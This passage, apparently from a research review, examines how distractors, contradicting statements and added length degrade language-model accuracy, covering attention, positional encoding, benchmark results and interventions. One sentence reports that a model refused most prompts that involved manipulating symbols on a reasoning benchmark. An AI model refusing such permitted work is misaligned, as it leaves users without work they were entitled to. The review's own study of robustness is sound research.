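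Sentences that shared only the format had little effect. Liu inserted up to five of them, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variance in loss. Liu's experiments don't isolate their effect in longer inputs, because every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more also contained a rival. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from larger models in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 about 20,000 tokens of records about fictional characters, such as the name of a character's castle. When all 300 records had the same template but named different people, Claude's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.89 and GPT-4.1's from 1.00 to 0.97. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and about a third of the calls to Claude had failed for technical reasons. A shared format alone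 therefore seems to have a real but small effect.

### Ambiguous prompts and outdated values

Nothing in Liu's competing prompts marks 4821 as the true code, so even a reader with perfect memory would have to guess at random among the river's codes. Such a reader would be right half the time with one rival code and a quarter of the time with three. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens with at least one rival, the models' accuracy was 0.25 to 0.52, about what guessing would give. At 32,000 tokens, guessing would succeed about 2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did better than that.

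The same problem affects a test by Ghaffari and colleagues. They placed a sentence with a secret code among 50 other sentences and varied how many of these were decoys, identical to the sentence with the code except for the number. The table compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with the accuracy of picking at random from the codes in the prompt.

| Decoys | Gemma's accuracy | Random pick |
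|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

With only 15 trials for each number of decoys, the two sets of results are practically the same. The first decoy left the question without a single right answer, so the steep fall after it doesn't show that the model had become unable to find the evidence. The experiments show that the models don't favour the designated evidence over the decoys, but not that a better reader would.

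*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested whether models can discount contradicting statements when the prompt gives them a reason to. The prompt repeatedly updated the value of each of 46 categories and asked for the latest value of each, with instructions that made the earlier values plainly outdated. Accuracy still fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of updates. At 400 updates per category, nearly all the mid-sized models scored zero, while the largest kept fairly high accuracy. The wrong answers were at first values from just before the final update. As the number of updates grew, they became much older values, and with the most updates they were often values that had never appeared. Inserting notes that told the model to forget the earlier updates helped only slightly.

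Wang and Sun also kept the input length fixed and varied how many of the 46 categories they asked for. Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, was almost perfect with two categories but scored below 5% with all 46. Length can't explain that drop, but the contradicting statements aren't the only cause either, since the model also had to produce 23 times as many answers.

The order of the updates changed how accuracy declined. When the updates were in random order, accuracy fell gradually. When they were in strict sequence, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a limit that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

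### Attention on the evidence as a predictor

Liu also recorded attention in every trial. For each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short prompts and measured their attention mass from the last token of the question to the evidence. Averaged over these heads, it was between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short prompts, depending on the model, and between 0.17 and 0.31 in the competing prompts.

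Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this attention mass explained 35 to 58% of the variance in loss, while the logarithm of the input's length explained 2 to 8%. The comparison somewhat favours attention, because most of these inputs differed in length by at most a factor of four. But attention also predicted loss better than length at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, where it explained 32% of the variance on Qwen2.5-1.5B and length explained 2%.

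The probability of the right answer falls more than proportionally as attention on the evidence decreases. In the fitted lines, halving the attention divides the probability by about 2.6 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and by almost 16 on OLMo-2-1B. Attention mass is therefore useful for ranking one model's prompts by risk, but the same value can indicate different risks in different models.

A straight line also describes the relation between attention and loss poorly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss climbs steeply only once attention on the evidence has fallen to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short prompt. This threshold could arise merely because prompts without rivals have high attention and no loss, while prompts with rivals have low attention and a large loss. Attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance among prompts without rivals, which gives this explanation some support. But it can't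 be the whole explanation, because attention still predicted the loss in the long competing prompts, all of which contained rivals.

The model degrades gracefully when the added text is neutral filler, with hardly any loss, but not when it includes contradicting statements. At 2,048 tokens, the average loss on Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.03 with no contradicting statements, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two, 2.48 with three, and 3.45 with six or more. The first contradicting statement caused the largest increase. Accuracy gives little warning, because attention on the evidence can fall a long way while every answer stays correct, until a small further fall crosses the threshold and changes the answers.

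Liu measured attention but never changed it, so these results don't show that lost attention causes the errors. Studies that did intervene provide some evidence. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, found a group of heads that control a model's overall attention, and raising these heads' attention to relevant text reduced distraction. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tried a cruder intervention. They lowered the softmax temperature in Llama-3.1-8B, which exaggerates the differences between scores and should favour the best match, but accuracy fell whatever the share of distracting passages in the input. They suggest that the model had learned to work at the normal temperature, so the change disrupted more than the balance between evidence and distractors.

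### Why attention thins out as text is added

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* puts an upper limit on the weight that any one token can receive among *n* tokens. If *δ* is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores and the temperature is 1, the limit is

$$a \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

With a gap of 8, as in the worked example, no token's weight can exceed 2,981/*n*. A model with a finite vocabulary has bounded scores, so the proof covers every head that can attend to the whole input. Each token's weight must therefore approach zero as the input grows, but a score advantage of 9.8 still gives the evidence a weight of 0.35 among 32,768 filler tokens.

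Gao and colleagues measured such gaps in heads of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, using real questions and passages from Wikipedia. The passage with the answer scored about 7 to 10 higher than a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 higher than "hard" distractors, which are passages that a keyword search returned for the same question but that don't contain the answer. Suppose an answer passage of 125 tokens is among 128,000 other tokens, with gaps of 8 for filler and 2.5 for hard distractors. If all the other text is filler, the answer passage gets 0.74 of the attention. Its share falls to 0.10 when a tenth of the other text is hard distractors, and to 0.01 when all of it is.

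Gao and colleagues kept the input at 128,000 tokens and raised the proportion of hard distractors from zero to 100%. Accuracy also dropped early. On one set of questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total decline came as the proportion rose from zero to 10%, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline. A model with 80 billion parameters showed the same early drop.

Ghaffari and colleagues approach the problem through the single strongest distractor. Suppose that the scores of *N* distractors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*, and that the evidence's score has a ceiling. Let *b* be the score at which one distractor alone pushes the evidence below the share of attention the model needs, and let *a*₀ be the highest accuracy the model can have without that share. Then

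$$\text{accuracy} \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^{N}$$

where Φ(*b*/*σ*) is the probability that one distractor scores below *b*. Raising it to the power *N* gives the probability that all of them do. If *b* is three standard deviations above the average distractor, that probability is 0.87 for 100 distractors, 0.26 for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000.

The highest of *N* normal draws grows roughly as *σ* times the square root of 2 log *N*, so the evidence's margin must grow at that rate to stay above them all. The required margin is about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors, 3.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for a million. This margin is necessary but not sufficient, because many weak distractors can together take attention from the evidence even if none scores higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accounts for their sum and finds that keeping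 the evidence's share of attention constant requires a margin that grows faster, as log *N*.

The normal distribution described real attention poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, a few sentences received far more attention than that distribution predicts, and with 100 distractors the scores were no longer independent. The predicted maximum was still close in Llama 3 8B, where the measured maximum was 93 to 97% of the prediction. In Gemma, the prediction was close for 20 and 100 distractors but much too low for 50.

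Gemma nevertheless answered every question correctly with up to 400 sentences of generic filler. Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that *N* should count only distractors that score close to the evidence. That fits Liu's results, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because their behavioural tests don't measure *N* independently of the errors it is meant to explain.

Sharper attention would not solve the problem of contradicting statements. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed one query among a growing number of random keys, varying how strongly attention favours the best match. Below a critical sharpness, the head averages over many keys. Near it, a handful of keys share most of the weight, and above it, the closest key gets all the weight. A head above the critical sharpness would ignore any amount of filler, but it would give all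 its weight to a contradicting statement that matched the question slightly better than the evidence did.

### The case that length alone does harm

These theories concern tokens that the model can attend to. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that lengthening an input harms performance even when the added text gives the model nothing to attend to. They put a problem's evidence at the start of the prompt, its question at the end and filler in between. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of added text, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

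They then replaced the filler essays with whitespace, and finally masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. The position numbers still counted the masked tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
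| School mathematics | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice exams | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| Writing code | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

Liu reproduced the effect on the exam questions in two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens, and then applied the same masking to the river task. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96 to 99% of the time with the filler visible and 48 to 54% with it masked. For numeric filler the difference was 46 points. So the masking itself must cause the loss. Liu attributes this to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, since models never encounter such gaps in training. The effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

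This objection is convincing for the masked experiments, but Du and colleagues also ran other experiments. With about 7,000 tokens of visible essays in the input, Llama's accuracy at adding variables fell by 59 points, while its score for exact recitation fell by only 8. They also put whitespace before the evidence, which kept the evidence right next to the question, and still found drops of up to 20 points at 30,000 tokens.

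Liu found that 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas the same amount of visible neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Liu didn't test longer neutral text on these questions, and accepts that length may harm reasoning even though it doesn't harm retrieval.

Larger models were less sensitive, though not consistently. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added variables perfectly. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. A Claude model lost 68 points on the exam questions but at most 6 on any other task. This looks more like an unusual reaction to one prompt format than a general effect of length.

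Two other studies found that extra length from ordinary text lowers performance only slightly. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus on questions about facts scattered through long text. On the simplest task, at 32,000 tokens, Opus scored 0.95 to 1.00 with the full text and 0.95 after three quarters of it was removed, provided that only distractors were cut. When the same amount was cut regardless of content, it scored 0.30. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models had to process many items in one prompt. Padding each item with neutral sentences more than doubled the input but barely changed the success rate.

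The competition account does not easily explain a different result. Gao and colleagues started with about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors and 105,000 tokens of random Wikipedia passages, and removed only the random passages. If hard distractors draw almost all the competing attention, this should hardly improve accuracy. Yet until the input was down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose about as much as it did when they started with the reverse mixture and removed hard distractors. Removing hard distractors had a clear advantage only below that length, as the amount remaining approached zero.

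*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) also found that competition explained only part of the damage. The researchers gave two small models one passage with the answer and 19 others that a search had ranked as relevant to the question. For Phi-2, a Microsoft model, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 52.5% with the right passage alone to 24.5% with all 20. Replacing 15 of the 19 with unrelated passages of the same length raised this only to 30.5%. The other four relevant passages may account for much of the remaining drop, as the front-loaded pattern would suggest. In a separate test with up to 79 relevant passages, accuracy declined slowly and without a threshold. That test did not screen out passages that happened to contain the answer, so some of the added text may have helped the model.

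Length may do harm even without a competing statement because of how models represent position. Most use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so that the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. In a typical design, the fastest pair makes more than 5,000 full turns over 32,768 tokens and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) show in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that over long distances the fast pairs act like noise in the score. For the same query, a relevant word that scores higher than an irrelevant one at close range can then score lower at some greater distance, although the content of both is unchanged.

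They call this semantic reversal, and across 49 task settings their diagnostic scores indicated it mainly in reasoning tasks. In retrieval tasks, the main weakness was difficulty telling neighbouring positions apart. Adjusting the strength of the fast pairs, without retraining, raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B. These are best-case gains, but they are stronger evidence than the diagnostic scores because they come from an intervention on the suspected mechanism. They also make it plausible that distance itself can harm reasoning even where neutral filler leaves retrieval intact.

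## Irrelevant facts in reasoning problems

In long inputs, the most damaging text gives a competing answer to the question. An irrelevant fact in a mathematics problem does not contradict anything, but a model can still use it in the calculation.

### One added sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues built GSM-IC, an early test of whether irrelevant facts mislead models, by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of school mathematics problems. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years, then asks for Jessica's age now. The added sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica 20 years ago, but the answer is 24 with or without it.

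Two OpenAI models of the time were tested on 4,000 of the 58,052 variants generated from 100 problems. The prompt included one worked example so that the models would write out their steps (chain-of-thought prompting). Codex, the main model, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the variants. It solved every tested variant for only 6 of the 100 problems. That criterion is strict, since about 40 variants of each problem were tested. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each variant would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

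Some of the drop may come from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, which inflates accuracy on the original problems. But this selection can't explain why accuracy varied with the kind of sentence added. Accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was off the problem's topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Sentences that mentioned a character from the problem lowered accuracy more than sentences about someone new, while the size of the number in the sentence had less effect.

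The wrong solutions show two ways an irrelevant sentence can cause errors. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's soap costs $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With one style of prompt, Codex used the 10 in its calculation and got $960. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it repeated the sentence and left the 10 out of the calculation, but still counted 12 bars of soap instead of six.

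Codex could still solve these problems. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions for each variant, at least one was right 99.7% of the time, and a majority vote among them raised accuracy to 88.1%. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.

### More distractors and longer solutions

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated GSM-DC, a collection of problems with a chosen number of distractors. Varying that number shows how the damage grows, which adding a single irrelevant sentence can't. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities, with arrows showing which quantities determine which others. One path through the graph leads to the answer, and the distractors are quantities off that path.

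In a two-step example, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the task is to find the number of Zion Markets. The hard version adds a dozen or more statements about other shops on other campuses. Their wording doesn't distinguish them from the two relevant statements. Later knockout experiments reuse problems from both GSM-IC and GSM-DC.

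Yang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems per setting. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy on final answers fell less. Final answers are also easier to get right by luck, because the problems use arithmetic modulo 5, which allows only five possible answers.

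Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to $m^{\delta}$, where *m* is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, they report that *δ* grows from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. An exponent of 0.49 can't be right for the accuracies above, because it would raise an error rate of 57% to more than 200%. Those accuracies imply an exponent of about 0.13. Errors do increase with the number of distractors, but the formula is at best a rough description.

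The added statements also make each problem longer and push the needed statements apart, and GSM-DC has no neutral filler to separate these effects. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, give reason to think this scattering matters. They placed one target problem among as many as 49 others and tested five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. On mathematics, accuracy mostly held steady as the number of other problems rose. It fell more when those problems shared the target's topic but required a different operation. Shuffling the sentences of all the problems together cut accuracy much more, from 89.5% to 55.1%. GSM-DC also mixes its distractors among the needed statements, so competition may explain only part of the drop in accuracy on GSM-DC.

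Training on problems that contain irrelevant facts, or distractors, helped a small model solve them. Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. On test problems of the same lengths with distractors, the copy trained without distractors got 35.9% right and the copy trained with many got 78.0%. Both scored about 82% on problems without distractors. The benefit was smaller on problems of 16 to 22 steps with distractors, where the copy trained without them scored 13.2% and the copy trained with many scored 18.6%.

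### Reasoning models with noisy inputs

Newer reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, so they can check whether each fact is relevant. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models on NoisyBench, a set of 2,766 questions from 11 existing benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks test answering from retrieved documents, three test reasoning, three test alignment (for example, whether answers reflect social bias), and two test the use of software tools.

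Each question came in four versions: alone, with random documents, with random chat history from other users, and with a "hard negative", which is text that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. The document benchmarks already had their own hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. Lee and colleagues then used a language model to screen out texts that changed the answer or gave it away. The table shows each model's average score over the 11 benchmarks.

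| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

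The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is the last model's loss with hard negatives, and it depends heavily on the type of average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores, and one of this model's tool-use scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the losses are still large, at 45% instead of 80% for this model and 29% instead of 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

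The effect of distractors also varies by task and model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.7 with the question alone and 81 to 83 with each kind of distractor. The competition has only 30 problems, so that gap is equivalent to one or two problems. On a set of logic problems, hard-negative distractors cut the same model's score from 70.2 to 35.2. Smaller models lost more on AIME. Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 82.7 to about 60 with every kind of distractor.

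Most of these scores count a question as solved if any of several attempts (eight by default) is right. Codex's results on GSM-IC show that a large set of samples often includes a correct solution even when a distractor makes the typical sample wrong. A user who asks only once may therefore see accuracy fall more than the table suggests.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text alone can undo a model's alignment, but their main examples come from tests with hard negatives. In those tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the social-bias questions fell from 94.0 to 60.5, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models still scored 90.0 and 87.0. Better evidence for the claim is that random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on questions about survival instinct from 84.4 to 53.7.

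### Whether longer reasoning or training helps

Lee and colleagues sorted distractors into five groups by their similarity to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Lee and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that more computation gives worse answers. But a similar distractor could cause both the extra reasoning and the errors, in which case the extra reasoning itself would be harmless. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning.

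A better test limits the reasoning and leaves the distractor in place. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with five open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics problems with an irrelevant condition added. Stopping the reasoning after 4,096 tokens raised average accuracy on these problems from 53.7% to 62.4%. Accuracy on the original problems barely changed (65.2% and 65.3%). Some of the gain may come from the researchers' 16,384-token limit on every response, since an unfinished solution has no answer to mark. Even so, long reasoning lowered these models' accuracy on problems with distractors instead of protecting them.

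Most of the remedies Lee and colleagues tried helped little or not at all. These included a prompt designed for finding information in long inputs, automatic methods for rewriting the prompt, and fine-tuning on example answers. Reinforcement learning worked better, particularly with a second reward for picking out the helpful information during the reasoning. With hard negatives, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 24.6 before training, 31.5 after training with a reward for right answers only, and 33.4 with both rewards. A 30-billion-parameter model improved only from 41.6 to 44.4. The paper reports a much larger gain for the smaller model with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but the 11 scores behind the 55.5 figure average 44.7.

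These gains are small compared with those of Yang and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same narrow type of problem. Lee and colleagues took their training questions and random distractors from different sources than the test, which is closer to how a trained model would be used on problems with new distractors.

### Newer frontier models

The experiments above used models from 2025 or earlier. More recent frontier models have done well on related tests. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition problems in 13 ways, for example by laying it out in a "snake" pattern. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so this figure is weak evidence about its reasoning.

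*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) instead corrupted the steps of a solution that the model had to continue. GPT-5.2 lost 7% of its accuracy when the corruption was a mathematical error. In several of the tests, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed by at most four percentage points. Smaller models lost much more accuracy, and some carried the error through to the final answer.

The evidence so far therefore suggests that models strongly resist damaged text and faulty steps, with some exceptions. This resistance may not extend to irrelevant facts, because a model can repair a scrambled sentence without deciding whether the sentence matters. The benchmarks of altered text and corrupted steps do not test irrelevant facts, and neither do studies of typing errors in mathematics problems, such as *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026).

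### Attention to distractors in right and wrong answers

Lee and colleagues also compared attention in right and wrong answers. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic problems with a distractor, an added sentence that looked related. One problem begins with a cat and a dog, and its distractor gives a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. The model put far more attention on the distractor's tokens when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This agrees with Liu's finding that low attention on the evidence predicts failure.

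A correlation between attention to the distractor and errors doesn't show that the attention caused the errors. A model has to process a sentence to establish that it is irrelevant, and Lee and colleagues accept that some of the attention may serve this purpose. The mistake could also cause the attention. If the model starts using the 46% early on, its heads may attend to the sentence again each time it copies or checks the number. Harder problems could also lead to both more rereading and more errors.

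*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) gives more direct evidence that heads can attend to a distractor and counteract its effect. Qu and Gomes added irrelevant clauses to school mathematics problems for Llama-3.3-70B. In each failed solution, they identified the first sentence that used a number found only in the irrelevant clause. They then calculated how much each head's attention to the clause raised or lowered the logit of that sentence's first token. To do this, they multiplied the attention weight by the value vector's effect on that logit, so the result can be positive or negative.

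In layers 23 to 36 of the model's 80, reading the clause made 163 heads push toward the mistaken sentence and 134 heads push against it. An attention map doesn't show which heads belong to which group.

Qu and Gomes next doubled the output of chosen heads on problems that the model had got wrong.

| Heads with doubled output | Share of failures corrected |
|---|---|
| 134 that push against the mistaken sentence | 0.51 |
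| 163 that push toward it | 0.33 |
| Both groups | 0.45 |
| 135 random heads from other layers | 0.19 |

The first row supports the idea that attending to a distractor can help a model reject it. The second row fits this idea less well, because strengthening heads that push toward the mistake should not correct it. But doubling a head's output amplifies everything the head writes, including information that doesn't come from the irrelevant clause, and the model also uses these heads on problems without distractors. When Qu and Gomes switched off the 163 heads, the model solved only 6% of the problems without distractors that it had previously solved. With the 134 heads switched off, it solved 47%, and with 135 random heads switched off, it solved 98%.

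### An internal direction for using an inserted premise

Fu and colleagues studied the model's running representation instead of its attention. Their method, SWEET, searches that representation for a direction (a particular combination of its numbers) that becomes active when the model uses an inserted premise. For each model, they chose 20 problems that it solved in their original form but failed when an irrelevant condition was added.

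They then fed the same written solution to the model twice, once after the original problem and once after the altered one, so any difference in the model's state had to come from the added condition. At each token of the solution, they measured how much the condition changed the probabilities for the next token. They kept the tokens with the largest changes, taking enough to account for half of the total change. For each layer, they averaged the difference in the running representation at those tokens and scaled it down where it varied a lot between problems, which gave a direction. They did this once with solutions written for the original problem and once with solutions written for the altered one, then averaged the two results.

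To interpret the direction, Fu and colleagues converted it straight into logits and checked which words it would make more likely. The top words included "also", "additionally", "given" and "mention", which suggests that the direction marks where a solution brings in another condition. In two of the five models, the top words also included "unrelated" or its Chinese equivalent, so the direction may be active when a model dismisses a premise as well as when it uses one.

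Fu and colleagues then measured attention from the tokens where the direction was strongest. They compared these tokens with others at a similar point in the same solution, because attention to the prompt fades as a solution grows longer. The tokens where the direction was strongest sent 1.6 to 3.5 times as much attention to the inserted condition, depending on the model. Both groups sent about the same amount of attention to the rest of the problem, so the effect was specific to the condition.

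The early layers showed hardly any difference. The ratio peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the layers, at about 5 to 6 in four models and about 3 in Qwen3-4B. This result links attention to a particular event in the solution, which is more informative than a total over right and wrong answers. It is still a correlation, and a token in a sentence that rejects the condition would probably attend to the condition too.

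The intervention in SWEET changes weights in the network, not attention weights. If *d* is the direction, with length 1, and *W* holds the output weights of a unit, the edited weights are

$$W' = W - d\,(d^{\top}W)$$

The unit then writes nothing along *d*, and the rest of its output stays the same. Fu and colleagues applied this to a quarter of the units in the feed-forward networks that contributed to the uptake direction. They also removed a second direction, which they associate with overthinking, from attention heads. They computed this direction from the average difference between whole solutions. The table gives accuracy averaged over five models and five mathematics benchmarks.

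| Edit | With distractor | Without distractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 65.2% |
| Uptake direction, removed from feed-forward units | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| Uptake direction, removed from attention heads | 60.6% | 64.2% |
| Overthinking direction, removed from attention heads | 61.1% | 67.9% |
| Full SWEET (first and third edits) | 65.5% | 67.2% |

Removing the uptake direction from feed-forward units, without changing any attention heads, gave most of the benefit. The damage from a distractor therefore depends both on how heads read it and on what the feed-forward networks do with the information afterwards. The edit also had the expected effect on behaviour, reducing by 77.5% the share of solutions that repeated wording from the irrelevant condition.

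Shorter reasoning may explain much of the improvement. Full SWEET shortened responses to problems with distractors by 23.3%. SEAL, an existing method for reducing needless reflection, does not target distractors, but it reached 62.7% accuracy on those problems, a gain about three quarters as large as SWEET's.

The edits also lowered accuracy on some problems, a drop that is hard to see in the averages. Qwen3-4B became better at problems with distractors, but its average accuracy on the original problems fell from 76.7% to 74.0%. On the original AIME problems alone, it fell from 54.4% to 40.0%.

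## An unrelated sentence before a factual question

An irrelevant fact in a mathematics problem can do harm because the model can use it in the calculation. "Computers are useful." contains nothing the model could use in this way to complete "The capital of Germany is", but the table of inserted texts showed that the sentence still lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and that a longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3.

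In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues tried to explain this loss by following the effect of unrelated text through five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also looked for a way to reduce the harm without stopping the models from using helpful text.

### How much the right answer loses

Over many factual questions, the average drop is smaller than in the example. Before each question, the researchers put either a short sentence about another kind of fact or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens. They rejected paragraphs that mentioned the question's subject, its answer or anything closely related to the answer. The table gives the average change in the right answer's logit and in its lead over the strongest competing word.

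| Model | Logit, after a sentence | Lead, after a sentence | Logit, after a paragraph | Lead, after a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |

The right answer's lead over its closest competitor matters more than its own logit, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If every logit fell by 1.45, no probability would change. When a short unrelated sentence came before the question, the logit of Llama's right answer fell by 1.45, but its lead shrank by only 0.28 because the closest competitor's logit fell almost as much. Most of the study's results concern the answer's own logit, so they can overstate how much the sentence harms the prediction.

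Other measurements suggest the loss is not universal. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop of 1.23 in Llama-3.1-8B after unrelated true statements, but a rise of 0.11 in the version trained to follow instructions. The earlier scaling study *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja and colleagues) found that an unrelated statement raised the right answer's logit in Pythia-6.9B by 0.38, whereas the table shows a fall of 0.53 for the same model, possibly because the later study picked the most damaging sentence for each question. Choosing sentences at random gave the same pattern with less damage.

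### From the added words to the last token

Kukreja and colleagues first checked whether the added sentence disturbs what the model retrieves about Germany. Feed-forward networks add related information to a word's running representation, so their output at "Germany" favours words associated with that country. The researchers converted these outputs directly into logits and compared those for a subject's own attributes with those for another subject's. The subject's own attributes scored higher in all five models, and an unrelated prefix barely changed the gap. The networks also add related information at "Computers".

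The researchers next studied how this content reaches the last token, where the model predicts the answer. In each model, they selected ten attention heads whose output depends on which word the heads read. When they replaced the value vector at one position with another word's and held the attention weights fixed, the heads' output shifted toward the new word, even though an attention map would look the same before and after the swap.

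Many copying heads perform induction, continuing a repeated pattern by promoting B after "A B ... A". The question about Germany repeats nothing from the sentence about computers, so induction can't explain copying from that sentence. To remove the repetition, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the first A with another word. The selected heads kept 7 to 26% of their effect on B, compared with −1 to 4% for a control group of induction heads. They call this remaining effect parroting. It can spread over several words at once, such as "computers", "mathematical" and "simulations".

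Copying from the prefix explains little of the lost support for Berlin. Blocking eight copying heads from reading an unrelated prefix changed the right answer's logit by −0.01 to +0.11, depending on the model. When the prefix was helpful, blocking the same heads lowered the logit by up to 0.13.

Other heads in the middle layers, which Kukreja and colleagues call relational readers, attend strongly to the answer when the prefix contains it. These heads gave 19 to 27% of their attention to the right answer in a helpful statement, but only about 1% to unrelated filler. The right answer still loses support when the prefix is filler, even though these heads attend to it so little.

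### Clean outputs and blocked attention

Kukreja and colleagues used the two interventions introduced earlier, blocking attention and restoring clean writes, to find out how the loss occurs despite such selective heads. They applied both to every attention head in the middle third of the layers, but only at the last token.

Blocking attention to the prefix raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. Restoring the heads' outputs to their values from a run without the prefix had a much larger effect, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of a helpful sentence's benefit that the same restoration removed.

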